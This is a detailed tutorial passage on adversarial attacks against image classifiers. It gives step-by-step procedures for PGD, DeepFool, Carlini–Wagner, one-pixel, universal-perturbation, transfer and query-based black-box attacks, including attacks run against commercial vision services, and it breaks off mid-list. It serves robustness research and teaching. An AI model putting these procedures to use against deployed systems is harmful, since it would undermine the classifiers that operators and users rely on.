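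*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives more exact figures for the same kind of network, which classified about 78% of unaltered images correctly. At ε = 8, repeated steps away from the correct class reduced accuracy to 26.4%. One step towards the least likely class reduced it to 27.2%, and repeated steps towards that class reduced it to 1.8%. FGSM reduced it to between 31% and 37% over budgets from 2 to 32. Repeating the step helped only a little when the attack moved away from the correct class but far more when it moved towards the least likely one, so an attacker evidently has to choose the loss as carefully as the number of steps.

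### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general method for optimisation under constraints and is much older than research on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues observed that iterative FGSM is essentially PGD applied to the negative of the loss, which is why the name refers to descent although the attacker is pushing the loss up. They ran it from random starting points. For an L∞ budget ε, a step size α and T steps, the attack works as follows:

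1. Draw each δᵢ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(g) to δ.
4. Project δ back into the budget: replace any δᵢ above ε with ε, and any below −ε with −ε. Also clip x + δ to the valid range of inputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete.
6. Restart from step 1 as often as computing time allows, and keep the δ with the highest loss.

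Projection replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018, *Lecture 11*, notes from a course that Mądry taught). For the L∞ norm, this means clipping each value separately. For the L2 norm, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation, multiplying δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ is greater than ε. With a budget of 0.25, for example, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and becomes (0.15, 0.2). In step 3, the L2 version adds α · g / ‖g‖₂ instead of α · sign(g). A targeted attack uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the step.

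The step size α needs care. A random start can put a pixel at one end of its allowed range when the best value is at the other, 2ε away. If α times the number of steps T is less than 2ε, the attack may run out of steps before reaching that value. If α is too large, the attack keeps overshooting it. In their broader tests, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, for a total of 2.5ε, which is more than enough to cross the whole range.

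It is easy to overlook that an attack's steps are too few or too small to use its full budget. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, generated training examples with a nominal budget of 0.3 but took only ten steps of 0.01 from the original input. As they acknowledge, no value could move by more than 0.10, so the attack could use only a third of its budget.

Attackers use restarts because a deep network's loss can have many local maxima (points from which every small step lowers the loss), and an attack that climbs the gradient can get stuck on a poor one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs for each image ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the budget, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that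 no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a handful of restarts should find nearly as high a loss as thousands would.

### When repetition helps

On a linear classifier, several small steps work no better than a single FGSM step because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In the three-input example, three steps of 0.05 lower the score from 0.4 to 0.225, then 0.05, then −0.125. The steps end at the same point as the single FGSM step, and projection would undo a fourth step.

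Rivas and Frank found the same thing on real data. They trained classifiers on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and let the attacker change six numeric fields, including age and weekly working hours. For logistic regression, FGSM and ten-step PGD gave identical results to every reported digit. At ε = 0.3, measured in standard deviations of each field, both attacks lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) from 76.45% to 64.12%.

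The result is more surprising for a small neural network with one hidden layer, where FGSM left 62.77% and PGD left 62.75%. The network is nonlinear, but evidently not enough for PGD's extra steps to matter within this budget. A tester would lose very little by running only FGSM on a classifier like this.

For repetition to help, the gradient has to change direction within the budget. Suppose a score depends on the changes to two inputs, δ₁ and δ₂, as follows:

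s = 0.15 − δ₂ + 2·|δ₁ − 0.15|

A network with two rectified linear units can compute the absolute value in this formula. With no perturbation, the score is 0.45, which means class 1, and slightly increasing either input lowers it. With ε = 0.3, FGSM raises both inputs by 0.3. This overshoots the best value of δ₁, so the score falls only to 0.15, which is still class 1.

With steps of 0.1, both changes are 0.2 after two steps, and the score is 0.05. The slope for δ₁ reversed when δ₁ passed 0.15, so the third step lowers δ₁ to 0.1 and raises δ₂ to 0.3. The score falls to −0.05 and the prediction flips. Smaller steps would get closer to the lowest possible score, −0.15.

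PGD can therefore change some pixels by less than ε, whereas FGSM changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) shows this with a photograph of peppers and a budget of 16/255. FGSM changed the prediction from "bell pepper" to "doormat". PGD changed some pixels by less and still produced a wrong class with almost complete confidence.

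### How much stronger PGD is on deep networks

In the original comparison, Mądry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. An ordinary network classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly, but only 27.5% under FGSM and 0.8% under PGD. For a version ten times as wide, the figures were 95.2%, 32.7% and 3.5%. Testing only with FGSM would suggest that these networks still classify about three in ten attacked images correctly, when an attacker using PGD could make them misclassify almost all.

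The gap was even larger for a network trained on FGSM examples. It scored 90.9% under FGSM, higher than its 87.4% on unaltered images, because it had learned to recognise the regular patterns that this attack produces. Its accuracy under PGD was zero. Belyaeva and colleagues strongly discourage using FGSM in attacks or defences, and that advice seems right for deep networks.

More steps and restarts also lower accuracy on networks that are harder to attack. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples for robustness, then attacked it with ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered digits and 95.6% under FGSM. PGD reduced accuracy to 93.2% with 40 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The last attack takes 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. Restarts can strengthen the attack even if the final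 losses are similar, because a small difference is enough to change the class of an image close to the decision boundary.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, repeated the comparison on MNIST as a teaching exercise. They trained a small convolutional network for two passes through the data and attacked all 10,000 test digits. PGD took 20 steps of size 0.01 from one random start.

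| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | none |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

The attacks are almost equally effective at ε = 0.02, as expected if the loss is nearly linear over such a short distance. They differ most at intermediate budgets and converge again at ε = 0.30, where the network makes hardly any correct predictions under either attack. In one example at ε = 0.15, FGSM changed the network's prediction for an image of a 7 from "7" with 99.86% confidence to "1" with 70.69% confidence.

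The study confirms that PGD is stronger than FGSM on an ordinary small network, but the accuracies it reports under PGD are probably too high for the larger budgets. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2, while the allowed range is 0.3 wide at ε = 0.15 and 0.6 wide at ε = 0.30. The rule that Mądry and colleagues used would give steps of about 0.019 and 0.038, respectively. Better settings would probably widen the gap between the attacks at ε = 0.15, so the small steps do not cast doubt on the ranking.

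Hummel and colleagues also repeated the PGD attack at ε = 0.15 with five random seeds, and accuracy varied only between 32.36% and 32.54%. The average therefore hardly depends on the random start, but the network may have classified different digits correctly in each run. If so, an attacker who kept the best of the five attempts on each digit would have reduced accuracy further. Because the seeds changed only the attack, the experiment doesn't measure how much the results would vary between separately trained networks, let alone on photographs.

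PGD's advantage may also disappear when the attacker has to prepare the examples on a model other than the target. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) used a neural network to make malware examples, then tested them against a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. FGSM succeeded more often than PGD at every budget, with a best success rate of 52.89% compared with 45.19% for PGD. PGD's perturbations were about 21% smaller on average, which may explain some of the difference.

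Even with full access to the model, PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget, so accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues had this problem with their own MNIST network. L2 PGD could not find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, a budget large enough to change which digit a person sees. An attack that used only the predicted classes, and no gradients, showed that the network was much weaker than it had appeared under PGD.

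In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), Zou, Singelée and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network in the usual way and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct guesses. PGD reduced the first to 5% accuracy but the second only to 56%. The second network's gradients were small and unstable in direction, so PGD's steps made little progress toward a misclassification. Adversarial images made on ordinarily trained networks still fooled the second network.

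## Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

PGD starts from a budget and raises the loss as far as the budget allows. An attacker can also turn the problem round, fixing the outcome and looking for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ with f(x + δ) ≠ c(x)

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t, where t is the wrong class the attacker chose. In both cases x + δ must also be a valid input, so every pixel of an image must stay between 0 and 1.

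These attacks produce a distance for each input. From the distances for a whole test set, a tester can compute robust accuracy at any budget ε, which is the share of inputs whose distance is greater than ε. With PGD, the tester has to run the attack again for each budget. Like accuracy under PGD, these distances are only upper bounds, because a better attack may find a closer adversarial example.

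### Why the answer depends on the norm

The three-input classifier has the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.6, which is 0.4 at the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4). An attacker who lowers the score by 0.4 reaches the decision boundary, and the slightest further change flips the prediction. The cheapest way to get there is different for each norm:

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | L0 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
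|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | (−0.2, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| L2 | (−0.152, 0.076, −0.038) | 3 | 0.175 | 0.152 |
| L∞ | (−0.114, 0.114, −0.114) | 3 | 0.198 | 0.114 |

The L2 and L∞ perturbations point in the same directions as the single-step attacks for those norms. Under L0, lowering only x₁ by 0.2 is enough. Raising only x₂ by 0.4 would also work and has the same L0 size, although the change is twice as large. Changing only x₃ would not work if inputs must stay between 0 and 1, because x₃ would have to fall from 0.4 to −0.4.

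### The L-BFGS attack

No simple formula gives the closest point on a deep network's boundary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the class with a penalty. For a chosen wrong class t, they minimised

c · ‖δ‖₂ + L(x + δ, t)

while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second falls as the network gives t a higher probability. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates how a function curves from the gradients at its last few steps, and the attack is now known by that name.

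The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too large, the best δ is close to zero and the prediction doesn't change. If c is too small, the network predicts t, but the change is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore repeats the optimisation for different values of c and keeps the closest image that the network assigns to t. The result is an approximation of the true minimum. It would be exact if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips, but a deep network's loss is not convex.

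Szegedy and colleagues also used these distances to compare classifiers on MNIST. For a linear classifier with a test error of 7.4%, an average change of 0.062 per pixel was enough to bring accuracy to zero. For a network with two hidden layers and a test error of 1.64%, a change of 0.058 was enough, so the far more accurate model was slightly easier to fool. Heavily penalising large weights in the linear classifier raised the distance to 0.14 but also raised the test error to 20%.

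### DeepFool

L-BFGS is slow because the attacker has to solve a whole series of optimisation problems for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started instead from the one case with an exact answer. For a linear classifier with weights w, the shortest L2 route to the boundary is

δ = −s · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the three-input example, ‖w‖₂² = 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25. The step is −0.4 / 5.25 times (2, −1, 0.5), which gives the L2 perturbation in the table above. The new input, (0.348, 0.276, 0.362), has a score of zero. This puts it on the boundary but not past it, so DeepFool multiplies the perturbation by 1.02, which lowers the score to −0.008 and changes the prediction to class 0. For the L∞ norm, the step is −s · sign(w) / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, this gives the L∞ perturbation in the table.

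For a nonlinear classifier, the attacker treats the score as linear at the current point, steps to where this approximation reaches zero, and repeats. Suppose a single-input classifier has the score s = x² − 0.25, and the attack starts at x = 1. The score there is 0.75 and the slope is 2, so the first step lowers x by 0.375, to 0.625. The second step takes it to 0.5125 and the third to about 0.5002. The boundary is at 0.5, so x is still just on the original side, and multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02 moves it across.

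With more than two classes, the attacker has to decide which boundary to head for:

1. For every other class, compute how far its logit is below the predicted class's logit, and the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide the gap by the length of its gradient. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that class.
3. Step to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Repeat from the new point until the predicted class changes, then multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

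DeepFool is an untargeted attack. It is also greedy, because at each step it moves toward the decision boundary that looks nearest. That boundary may not lead to the closest adversarial example, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not claim that DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation.

The DeepFool paper compared its attack with L-BFGS on four small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. DeepFool's perturbations were between 4% and 23% smaller, and it ran more than 30 times as fast. For one CIFAR-10 image, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds, while L-BFGS took more than 50.

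The measured gap to FGSM is much larger, but the comparison favours DeepFool. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool changed an image by 0.19% of its L2 length on average, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. FGSM is designed for the L∞ norm, and the researchers used a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, although most images would have needed a smaller one.

### The saliency-map attack

An attacker who wants to alter as few pixels as possible cannot simply follow the gradient, because the number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, chose the pixels one step at a time. For a target class t, they computed two quantities for each input value:

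- α, the rate at which the output for t rises as the input value rises;
- β, the total rate at which the outputs for all other classes rise.

A useful pixel, with a positive α and a negative β, has a saliency of α · |β|. Every other pixel has a saliency of zero. The attacker changes the pixel with the highest saliency by a fixed amount, recomputes the saliency map, and repeats until the network predicts t or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

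In practice, very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each fails one condition, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which meets both and gives a saliency of about 26.6. These figures only make sense for logits, because probabilities always add up to 1, which would make β exactly −α for every pixel.

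On MNIST, the attack reached the chosen class in 97.10% of attempts and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. The changed pixels were set to full intensity, so a person can see them, but the digit remains readable. Searching through pairs of pixels becomes impractical for large images. For an ImageNet classifier with 299 by 299 colour pixels, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimated that each step would take 2³⁶ operations and counted the attack as a failure.

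### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the idea of a penalty but tested each part of it separately. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

where g measures how far the network is from predicting the target class t. Here c multiplies the second term, so raising it puts more weight on changing the class, the opposite of its effect in the L-BFGS attack.

**The objective.** They compared seven versions of g and preferred one based on logits:

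g(x′) = max( (largest logit among the other classes) − (logit of t), 0 )

This loss is zero once t has the highest logit, so the attacker gains nothing by going further. On MNIST with random targets, the cross-entropy loss also succeeded every time, but its perturbations were about 25% larger. Three versions based on probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of attempts.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to how probabilities change during the search. At the original image, the probability of t is almost zero and barely responds to small changes, so the attacker needs a very large c to start the search, about a million on average for one of these versions. Once the probability starts to rise, the same c makes the distance term negligible. Logits change roughly in proportion to the distance travelled, so one value of c can suit the whole search.

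**Valid pixels.** Ordinary gradient descent can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by writing each pixel of the altered image as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and searching over wᵢ. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. For example, wᵢ = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, and wᵢ = 2 gives 0.98. The attacker can then use any optimiser without clipping. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each variable. The change of variable is a well-known part of the attack, but it made little difference to the distances. With the logit objective and random targets, the average L2 change was 3.47, compared with 3.41 when they simply clipped the pixels after every step.

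In the three-input example, the gap between the two logits is the score s, so the attacker minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(s, 0) for a chosen constant c. With c = 0.1, the best perturbation is (−0.1, 0.05, −0.025), which lowers the score only to 0.1375, so the prediction is still class 1. For any c above about 0.152, the best perturbation is the exact L2 answer from the table.

The choice of c matters more for deep networks. If c is large, gradient descent initially focuses on changing the class and does too little to keep the distance small. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, repeatedly halving the range of candidates. In their comparison of objectives, they used 20 values of c and 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000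 steps per image. Far fewer steps would usually be enough, since Adam was mostly close to its final answer after 1,000 of the 10,000.

The other two norms need extra steps. For L0, the attacker runs the L2 attack, finds the changed pixel that contributes least to the result, fixes it at its original value and repeats until the attack fails. For L∞, the attacker penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold. Penalising only the largest change works badly, because when the search reduces the change to one pixel, the change to another becomes the largest.

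All three versions succeeded on every image tested. On ImageNet, the untargeted L2 distance averaged 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. On MNIST with random targets, the L0 version changed 16 pixels on average, while two variants of the saliency-map attack changed 45 and 56. The advantage was much smaller for L∞, where the new attack needed a perturbation of 0.16 on MNIST, compared with 0.19 for iterative FGSM.

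In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet experiments, changing each pixel by one brightness level was enough, on average, only for untargeted attacks. Attacks aimed at a random class needed about one and a half levels, and those aimed at the hardest class needed about two and a half, which is still far too little for a person to notice. The averages therefore don't support the paper's claim that one level is enough to produce any chosen class.

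### How the attack broke defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks partly to test defensive distillation, which at the time was one of the most promising defences. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed it the year before. It changes the softmax function by dividing every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence works as follows:

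1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to make the network's output less sensitive to changes in the input. They tested the network with the saliency-map attack, which was allowed to change at most 112 input values. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

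In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner showed that adversarial examples still existed after defensive distillation. They modified the saliency-map attack to shrink the logits before the softmax step and made two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Their longer paper explains why the original attack had failed. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times as large, to make up for their being divided by the temperature. When the temperature is set back to 1, these large logits enter the softmax function undivided. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the logits gives the less likely class a probability of 0.7%. A gap of 500 gives it about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient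 also becomes zero, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. But multiplying both logits by 100 does not move the decision boundary, which is where they are equal.

The Carlini–Wagner attacks use the logits directly, and they reached the target class on 100% of images for both ordinary and distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large the change was, so the average distances say more than the success rates. These are for random targets:

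| Data and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 (pixels) | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Even on the distilled networks, the L0 attack changed far fewer values on average than the 112 that Papernot and colleagues had allowed, so the lack of a size limit does not explain the difference from the original results. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. This fits the MNIST results better than those for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. But the larger distances are still tiny. An L∞ change of 0.023 is about six brightness levels out of 256.

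"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. As the temperature rose, the saliency-map attack failed more often, but the average distance to the nearest adversarial example found by the L2 attack did not increase. Dividing the logits by the temperature before computing the gradient should have repaired FGSM too, but FGSM still failed, and the paper could not explain why.

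### One pattern for most images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that changes the predicted class of most images. They did not look for the smallest such pattern, only for one within a fixed bound, but they built it out of DeepFool steps:

1. Start with a blank pattern v and a set of training images.
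2. Add v to the first image. If the predicted class stays the same, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters it, and add that change to v.
3. If v is now too large, project it back to the bound.
4. Go through the remaining images in the same way, and repeat the whole pass until v changes the predicted class of enough images.

The patterns, computed from 10,000 training images with an L∞ bound of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, were almost invisible. They changed the predicted class of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 ImageNet images not used to compute them, depending on the network. For ResNet-152, the deepest of the six networks, the figure was 84.0%. Some of these images were already misclassified, so the share of correct predictions lost is somewhat lower.

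A pattern computed from only 500 images, one for every two ImageNet classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that a pattern often made models assign the same few labels to images from many different classes. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

Universal patterns make an attack much easier to carry out. Once the attacker has computed one, they only need to add it to each image, without gradients or further access to the model. The patterns also work on other networks to some extent, and one computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the predictions of each of the other five. Training on such patterns helped only a little. After five more passes through a training set that included them, a new pattern still fooled the VGG-F network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

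### One-pixel attacks

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) allowed the attacker to change only one pixel, but to any colour. The perturbation's L0 size (the number of pixels changed) is therefore fixed at 1, and the attacker chooses the position and colour that most favour a wrong class.

The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, a search method that does not need gradients. It starts with 400 random candidates, each consisting of a position and three colour values. In every round it produces 400 new candidates by combining existing ones, and a new candidate replaces its predecessor if it brings the network closer to the wrong class. The search runs for up to 100 rounds. It needs only the network's probabilities, but an average attack on a CIFAR-10 network took between 12,400 and 20,000 queries.

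The best-known result is that one pixel can fool a network on about two thirds of CIFAR-10 images. That figure comes from a version of the test set published on the competition website Kaggle, in which some images had been blurred, rotated or given random bad pixels. The test also included images that the networks misclassified to begin with. Su and colleagues later repeated it on the original images, using only those that the networks classified correctly:

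| Network | Kaggle images | Kaggle images, random pixel changes | Original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The original images give the better estimate. On the Kaggle images, even random changes to one pixel fooled the all-convolutional network about half the time, so many of those images must have been very close to a decision boundary. Attempts to force a particular wrong class succeeded only 3.6% to 6.0% of the time on the original images. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack had to change about six pixels on average to reach the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, which also suggests that one pixel is enough for only a minority of images.

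Changing one pixel made AlexNet misclassify 16.04% of 150 ImageNet test images, with an average confidence of only 22.91% in the wrong answers. The changes were large, shifting each colour value of the chosen pixel by well over 100 levels out of 256 on average. In a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a pixel changed this much can be visible as a stray dot.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) assessed 32 studies of these attacks. Differential evolution is still the most common method. Newer methods mainly improve speed, and one of them, RISOPA, which needs some access to the model, reportedly runs 57 times as fast. The review calls one-pixel attacks reliable and repeats the 68% figure for CIFAR-10 without saying that it comes from the altered images.

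Morshed and colleagues are more cautious about the evidence. Most of the studies used small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only four tested a wide variety of images. They also warn against ranking the methods by their published success rates, because the studies tested different networks under different rules. Nearly all of those networks were older convolutional designs. The studies include almost no measurements on vision transformers, a newer design used in many current image models, so they don't establish whether transformers are easier or harder to fool with one pixel.

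## Attacks without access to the model's internals

The one-pixel attack needs only the classifier's probabilities, but nearly all the other attacks described so far use gradients, which an outsider cannot compute. But outsiders can often send inputs to the classifier and see its output. If it returns a probability for each class, they can measure how small changes to the input affect those probabilities. If it returns only the predicted class, they can test successive inputs to move along the decision boundary. If they cannot send any test inputs, they can prepare adversarial examples on a model of their own.

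### Attacking a surrogate model

Models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, and a transfer attack exploits this. The attacker runs a white-box attack such as FGSM on a surrogate model, then sends the resulting input to the target. *Input threats*, a guide from the security nonprofit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project), lists possible surrogates, including another supplier's model for the same task, a model the attacker trains, and a stolen or downloaded copy of the target itself.

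An attacker with very little data can use the target to label more. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained surrogates this way:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a suitable type of model, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record the labels it returns.
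4. Train the surrogate on these inputs and labels.
5. For each input, compute the gradient of the surrogate's output for the recorded label. Create a new input by moving every pixel by 0.1 according to the gradient's sign.
6. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Step 5 picks directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, because new labels are most useful there. When the researchers tried random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

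The researchers uploaded MNIST digits to services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and each service automatically trained a classifier whose weights the researchers could not see. They attacked these classifiers, not the companies' own image-recognition products. The classifiers were 92% to 95% accurate on unaltered digits.

The researchers trained a surrogate model starting from 150 MNIST test digits and used it to make FGSM examples with ε = 0.3. The MetaMind classifier got 84.24% of these examples wrong. It got 78.72% wrong when the researchers started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. That surrogate recognised only 67% of the test digits, so a surrogate evidently doesn't have to be good at the task. With logistic regression surrogates and only 800 queries, the error rates were 96.19% for Amazon's classifier and 88.94% for Google's.

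These rates include the digits that the targets already misclassified, and ε = 0.3 is a large, visible change. The rates also don't carry over to every digit classifier. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested the same method on another MNIST network, with a surrogate of the same design and a larger ε of 0.4. The method succeeded in 40.6% of untargeted attacks and only 7.48% of targeted ones.

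Several things make transfer more likely:

- **A similar model.** Papernot and colleagues concluded that the surrogate's design had a limited effect, but their own figures vary a good deal. At ε = 0.4, transfer ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the best surrogate was the one with the target's exact design. Removing the convolutional layers did the most harm.
- **A larger change.** The target's boundary is not quite where the surrogate's is, so an example that barely crosses one may not cross the other. When the saliency-map attack changed 28.57% of the pixels instead of 7.14%, average transfer rose from 14.70% to 55.53%.
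- **Several surrogates.** A perturbation that fools a whole ensemble of models depends less on the quirks of any one of them.
- **Momentum.** The attacker adds a running average of earlier gradients to each step. This favours directions that stay useful throughout the attack over ones that fit a single point on the surrogate's surface.
- **Similar training data.** Against the MetaMind classifier, the surrogate that started from MNIST digits did better than the one that started from hand-drawn digits, though it also had 50 more starting images.

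Ensembles can be very effective. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which transfer reached 100% in some settings. But forcing a particular wrong answer from an unknown model is much harder than causing some error. When Liu and colleagues used an ensemble to attempt this against the commercial image service Clarifai, only 18% of their targeted examples worked, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018).

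The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as surrogates for every kind of classifier it studied except decision trees.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

When the target returns scores, the attacker can do without a surrogate. A score-based attack can estimate the gradient by finite differences. The attacker raises one input value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

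gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The attacker doesn't need the weights because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, which the target returns.

For the three-input classifier at (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), with h = 0.01, raising x₁ to 0.51 gives a loss of 0.505, and lowering it to 0.49 gives 0.521. The estimated gradient for x₁ is (0.505 − 0.521) / 0.02 = −0.80, which matches the exact value. Estimating the gradient for all three inputs takes six queries.

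A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so estimating a single gradient with two queries per value takes 536,406 queries. PGD with ten steps would need more than five million. In 2018, Clarifai charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries after a free allowance, so one gradient would have cost nearly $1,300.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of queries per round by never estimating a full gradient. Their attack, ZOO ("zeroth-order optimisation"), minimises roughly the same objective as the Carlini–Wagner attack but replaces the logits with log probabilities. In each round it estimates the gradient for 128 randomly chosen values and updates only those. For large images, it searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size, which leaves 3,072 values to optimise.

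On MNIST, ZOO succeeded in every untargeted attack, with perturbations only about 1% larger than those of the white-box version. On Inception v3, it fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 images, using up to 192,000 estimates, or 384,000 queries, per image. These perturbations were about three times as large as the white-box ones, though still hard to see. A targeted attack on one particularly difficult image made the network classify a bagel as a "grand piano". It ran for 20,000 rounds of 256 queries each, or about five million queries in total.

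Ilyas and colleagues needed far fewer queries because they changed all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds random noise u to the image, then subtracts the same noise, and compares the target class's probability P:

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] · u

The sum is over n random noise patterns, and σ sets their strength. The estimate moves towards patterns that raise the probability when added and away from those that lower it. With few patterns the estimate is rough, but PGD uses only the signs of its values and takes many steps, so the errors partly cancel. The researchers used a population of 50 per estimate for an image with more than 250,000 values.

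One attack with an L∞ budget of 0.05 made Inception v3 predict a randomly chosen class for 99.2% of 1,000 images, using a median of 11,550 queries.

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels with confidence scores that were not probabilities. They started from a photograph of a dog and gradually moved it towards a photograph of skiers, while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. This shows that the attack can work on a real service, but a single image, with a budget of 0.1, doesn't show how often it does.

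### Random search with Square Attack

An attacker who has scores can also skip the gradient altogether, try random changes and keep the ones that help. This sounds hopeless in such a large space, but Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made it faster than the gradient-estimating attacks they compared it with. The L∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
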